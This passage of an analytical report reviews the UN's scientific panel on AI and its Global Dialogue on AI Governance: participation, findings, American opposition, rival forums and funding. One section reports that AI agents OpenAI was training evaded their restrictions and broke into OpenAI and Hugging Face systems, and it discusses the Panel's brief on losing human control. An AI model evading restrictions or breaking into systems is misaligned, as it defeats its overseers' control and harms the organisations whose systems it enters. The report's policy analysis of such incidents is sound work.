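The first Co-Chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, grouped the Assembly's seven subjects into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Each theme had two co-leads, a minister and someone from outside government. *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (United Nations, 2026), their letter of 8 June, named ministers from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain. The other four co-leads were a co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai and the heads of three non-profits,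 DiploFoundation, the Partnership on AI and Lawyers Hub Africa.

The co-leads opened the sessions, helped to finalise the programmes and recorded points for follow-up. López and Tammsaar chose them from 366 expressions of interest, submitted by almost 200 people and organisations, after an initial analysis by the secretariat. Non-governmental figures held half of these posts, not far below their share of the IGF's advisory group, but they worked on themes that the two diplomats had already chosen.

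The programme published in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reserved three and a half hours of plenary time for government statements and two and a half hours for plenaries with both government and other speakers. Each theme had a session of up to three hours, but the sessions ran two at a time, so nobody could attend more than half of them in full.

These thematic sessions were the part most like the IGF, despite the fears about rev2. One panel's listed speakers included a vice president of Google, a co-director of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, and a former UN human rights chief. After the panels, states and stakeholders who had signed up in advance could speak, according to the UN's introduction to one of the sessions. Outside groups could also hold side events, mostly online. One of these, held by an IGF working group on the digital economy,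 was the closest thing to an IGF workshop, though it was not part of the main programme.

People who could not get a speaking slot had been able to submit written contributions. There appear to have been 1,600 of these, according to the automatic transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, which is garbled at this point. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Aneja and Gupta both work at the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, and Aneja was on the programme as a panellist. They credit the Co-Chairs with asking participants how the Dialogue should be structured and what it could add to existing initiatives, but find it unclear how far the answers will be used.

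Attendance figures vary a good deal:

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, speaking on 8 July | 2,200 | Over 100 |
| CADE, reporting on the Co-Chairs' summary | More than 3,000 | 163 |
| FES, a German political foundation | Around 4,000 | More than 170 |
| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |

Tammsaar's figures come from the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026), an account of a meeting the day after the Dialogue. The other figures appear in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Some of the larger numbers may include people who registered but did not attend, or who followed online. The count of 163 countries is the most reliable, because it also appears on the UN's page about the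 Dialogue. CADE also reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations took part.

The Co-Chairs' summary records four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it. The second is that closing the divides in computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet.

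Few if any delegations would disagree with any of this. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes in Geneva but is not among the four areas of convergence, although the related idea of "interoperable approaches" appears there. States did not negotiate the summary, so the convergence is what López and Tammsaar observed, not something governments have accepted.

In a read-out released in September, civil society coalitions asked for the summary to include red lines such as bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that enhances chemical or biological threats. None of these is among the areas of convergence. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* also lists their practical requests, including help with visas, speaking slots for civil society from developing countries and confirmation of speakers at least two weeks in advance.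 The coalitions advised the next Co-Chairs to attend the IGF and consult people there.

At the meeting on 8 July, several civil society organisations said they had been given no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Others asked how contributors were selected and what happened to their input. López acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Aneja and Gupta see a deeper problem in a process "whose terms are largely set by high-level state officials".

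Governments were also short of speaking time. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state. If all 163 delegations had spoken in the time reserved for government statements, each would have had about 77 seconds. Some of the complaints about exclusion therefore arose because the Assembly allowed only two days. More transparent selection would be fairer, but it would not create more speaking time.

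### New York, 3 and 4 May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the meeting's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Panel's next annual report is to inform the discussion. Tammsaar hopes the meeting will be more substantial than the first and more focused on practical results.

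Williams and Cha have a harder job than López and Tammsaar did, because they must also run the governments' consultations on common understandings. The Assembly set no date for these consultations. If Williams and Cha wait until after the New York meeting to hold them, they may have little more than four months before the session that reviews the Compact opens in September.

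## Can the Panel and the Dialogue affect how AI is governed?

Neither body can bind anyone, so their influence depends on whether people choose to use their work. In September 2025 Chatham House called them mostly powerless but judged that they could still set important global agendas on AI. A yearly report and a yearly meeting can at least affect which risks and benefits governments discuss. However, Chatham House doubted that such institutions could respond to an unpredictable global AI crisis.

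The argument for shared evidence is that few governments can assess AI themselves. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models. It also cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Without a source like the Panel, a ministry in one of these countries has to rely on what developers or more powerful governments tell it. Britain and the United States gain much less from the report because they have their own AI institutes.

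In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke puts more weight on later agreements. Many developing countries have spent years trying to change tax and debt arrangements that others designed, and they want to avoid the same position with AI. The consultations on common understandings give them a way to do that, because they lead to the review of the Global Digital Compact, where states could start negotiating a treaty. Governments can stop this process at any step, but Oweke sees the prospect of a concrete outcome as the Dialogue's advantage over the AI summits that individual countries have hosted since 2023.

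### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers seven domains, from AI science to child safety, and concentrates on general-purpose systems. It addresses some of the most pressing opportunities and risks but is not a full survey. The members plan to publish their first comprehensive report in 2027.

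The Panel's central finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also warns that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma" in which they can either decide with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late to intervene.

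Other findings concern who has AI and whom it serves. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. Developers train models for a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

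The Panel is fairly open about what it does not know. It reports that employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. It draws no overall conclusion about jobs. It also cannot say whether productivity gains on single tasks will lead to gains across an economy, or how much AI increases the risk of deliberately caused pandemics. Most awkwardly for a body that advises governments, its members counted over 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about which of them work.

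In a few places the members come close to making the recommendations their mandate rules out. They describe what "a balanced approach to AI governance" would include, and call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. They also say the global AI fund Guterres has proposed may help poorer countries. The remarks are mild, but the last two favour the UN, whose staff helped with the drafting.

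### The first thematic brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing evaded their restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts were already discussing the breach at a Brookings Institution meeting on 23 July, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Panel published a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September, which is fast for a group of 40 people with other jobs.

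The Panel had also changed its plans. In July it had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs, while leaving room for others. In June, the *EU Statement* (2026) had suggested nine subjects, including cybersecurity but not loss of control.

The speed limited what the Panel could produce. It released its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an "advance unedited version" and based it on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR and wider research. Much of the factual record was therefore already available, and the Panel mainly added its judgement. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that humans can control more capable ones. It declined to estimate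 how likely a severe loss of control is. The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any of them.

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accused the Panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. They argue that the system did what its developers built it to do, because the developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced rules weakly. They also object to wording that attributes motives to the agents, such as the statement that some "willingly" made a sacrifice for the group. They would put corporate liability first, whereas the Panel stresses the difficulties with liability, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for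 one firm.

The criticism of the wording is fair, and so is the point about liability, since governments can hold companies liable without first settling a scientific dispute about catastrophic risk. The contrast between misalignment and misconduct is less convincing. A company's poor training and supervision may be the reason its agents pursue a goal that nobody intended, so a government could accept both explanations and act on both. In its press release, the Panel also names neglected cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson.

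### Who has used the Panel's work?

The Panel timed the brief for the opening week of the Assembly's 2026 session. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements that week, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Panel deserves little credit for this increase. Governments had just learned of several security breaches by AI agents, and people inside the industry were calling for slower development.

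Secretary-General Guterres has been the most visible user of the Panel's work. At the July launch, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In September, he used his last address to the Assembly to urge leaders to regulate AI, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026).

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio and executives from three leading AI companies spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI that France had convened. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on safer designs. The Panel itself is not allowed to make such recommendations, but its Co-Chair evidently can, and delegates may not always notice the difference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,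 also called for faster and more accurate reporting of incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China.

The brief therefore covered a subject governments were ready to act on, but there is no evidence that it caused them to act. There is little evidence that any government has changed a law or a negotiating position because of either document. In its Geneva speech, the EU stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline, which is more an endorsement of having a Panel than a use of its findings.

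There is slightly better evidence that the preliminary report helped set the UN's agenda. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Brookings meeting, participants credited the report with extending the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. In the consultations before Geneva, governments had been the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But the Brookings remarks were anonymous and came from a small meeting of specialists.

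### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned as host of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and another followed in 2026. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they find "a suitable long-term international home".

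| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A resolution of the General Assembly | A commission from the British government |
| Leadership | Bengio and Ressa, elected by the members | Bengio |
| Secretariat | Coordinated by the UN's digital office | Britain's AI institute, for the time being |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |

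The two reports overlap considerably. Both cover biosecurity, personal autonomy, deepfakes, cyberattacks and job disruption, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The Panel cites the Safety Report for its own main theme, the evidence dilemma.

The Panel's answer is that other assessments are limited by geography, sector or a lack of continuity, while it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. This is a good argument that governments will listen to it, including those that had no part in the British project, because they can question the Panel's Co-Chairs in the Assembly and had a vote on its members. But a universal mandate does not make the science better, and on the safety of the most advanced models the Panel has so far added little to what the Safety Report covers. It contributes more on languages, agriculture,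 education and unequal access, but for its first brief it chose loss of control, which the Safety Report already covers.

Sharing a chair should help the two groups avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it also gives anyone who distrusts Bengio's views on catastrophic risk a reason to discount both reports. A merger would be one way to give the Safety Report a permanent home, but states would then have to agree on who appoints its authors.

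### American opposition

On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American official took part in the launch, although Microsoft and Meta did. According to CSIS, the Trump administration believes international rules would slow innovation and give China a way to exert influence, and it would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. CSIS expected the US rejection to make the Dialogue substantially less relevant in the near term.

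The United States has since become more willing to attend, but its position has hardly changed. Five months after it voted against the Panel's members, Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke at the Geneva Dialogue about adoption and economic growth. In September 2026 Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He accepted talks but rejected the global governance that many other governments want them to lead to. The deal with China on incidents suggests that the United States will cooperate on a narrow safety problem if it can choose the partner and the terms.

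The Panel can work without American approval, and other governments can use its findings. But American companies build many of the most capable models, so an agreement that requires developers to change their practices would have limited effect without the United States.

### Rival forums

China has consistently supported a central role for the UN. In 2025 its delegate warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and CSIS notes that decisions by international consensus would also dilute American influence. But China is also building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. The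 G7 and a series of national summits also discuss AI.

Some people at the Brookings meeting feared that the Chinese and American initiatives would together deepen the split between the two countries. They also had doubts about each initiative. Tanner and colleagues report that the Chinese organisation had no Western and few African participants, and that several people wondered what the American initiative, Pax Silica, had to offer.

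So far, governments do not seem to be choosing one forum over another. Costa Rica, whose ambassador co-led the negotiation of resolution 79/325, joined Pax Silica in June 2026. So did El Salvador, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Germany, which helps pay for the Panel.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the UN's advantage is that it offers a meeting where all countries have equal formal standing and companies and civil society also take part. It adds that this breadth makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that everyone accepts. One speaker at the Brookings meeting therefore compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating what other forums do. The UN could fill that role with little formal power, but only if those forums want to be coordinated.

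### Evidence in company hands

The developers of the most advanced models know far more about them than anyone else. The Panel writes that companies largely design the tests for their own products, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel has no right to demand data.

Others can obtain some of this evidence for the Panel. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and California has a reporting law. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of incidents. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigation gave the Panel a source besides the companies' accounts. The Panel will have more to assess as regulators and evaluators learn more, but it has little control over how quickly they do.

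### Staff, money and the dispute over the secretariat

The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own, so it relies on support "within existing resources" and voluntary contributions. Chatham House warned in 2025 that the secretariat might depend on donors, including technology firms, while the United States was cutting its UN funding. By July 2026 the listed donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. No technology company is listed, but the dispute over donors' ties to AI companies shows that industry influence remains a concern. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors, so a few of them could weaken it by withdrawing their funding.

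States also disagreed with parts of the UN over who should run the secretariat. The obvious candidate was the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Singh Gill. Oweke, who took part in the negotiation, recalls that member states did not want this office to run it alone. UN agencies were competing for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobbied governments on their own behalf. States therefore wanted to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on AI. They also wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help.

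In practice, Gill's office coordinates the secretariat, and other agencies supply many of its people. The preliminary report names 21 staff, including nine rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administration, which is meant to protect the Panel's independence. The September press release says the secretariat provides logistical, administrative and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". That is more than Oweke says governments intended, but 40 part-time experts could hardly have written a report in three months without that help.

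### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

In November 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* proposed that the new Co-Chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and for the structure of the New York meeting. The Center had already argued in a September article that the work between the two meetings would decide whether broad participation leads to any common political understanding. The first Co-Chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Panel cannot settle these political differences, but it could help diplomats choose subjects on which the evidence is good.

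Williams and Cha must choose their themes well before the Panel's next annual report, due in May 2027, so they will have to rely on the preliminary report and any briefs the Panel publishes in the meantime. Child protection looks like the most promising subject. It was a recurring theme of the first Dialogue, the Panel has found that AI-generated sexual abuse material is a growing threat to children, and the Panel plans to publish a brief on child safety. An agreement on child protection would be worth having, though it would not address the harder disputes over frontier models.

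Commentators give dates for the review of the Global Digital Compact ranging from September 2027 to some time in 2028. All these dates fall within the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which ends in September 2028. Guterres, the most prominent advocate of the Panel and the Dialogue, will have left office by the time of the review.

States could renew both bodies as they are. Oweke thinks they might also add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, start work on a legal instrument, or judge the bodies ineffective and end the UN's mandate on AI. The Panel's members serve until early 2029, but participants in the Brookings meeting noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. If states cannot agree, the Dialogue may therefore lapse first, and the Panel would lose the meeting where it is supposed to present its reports.
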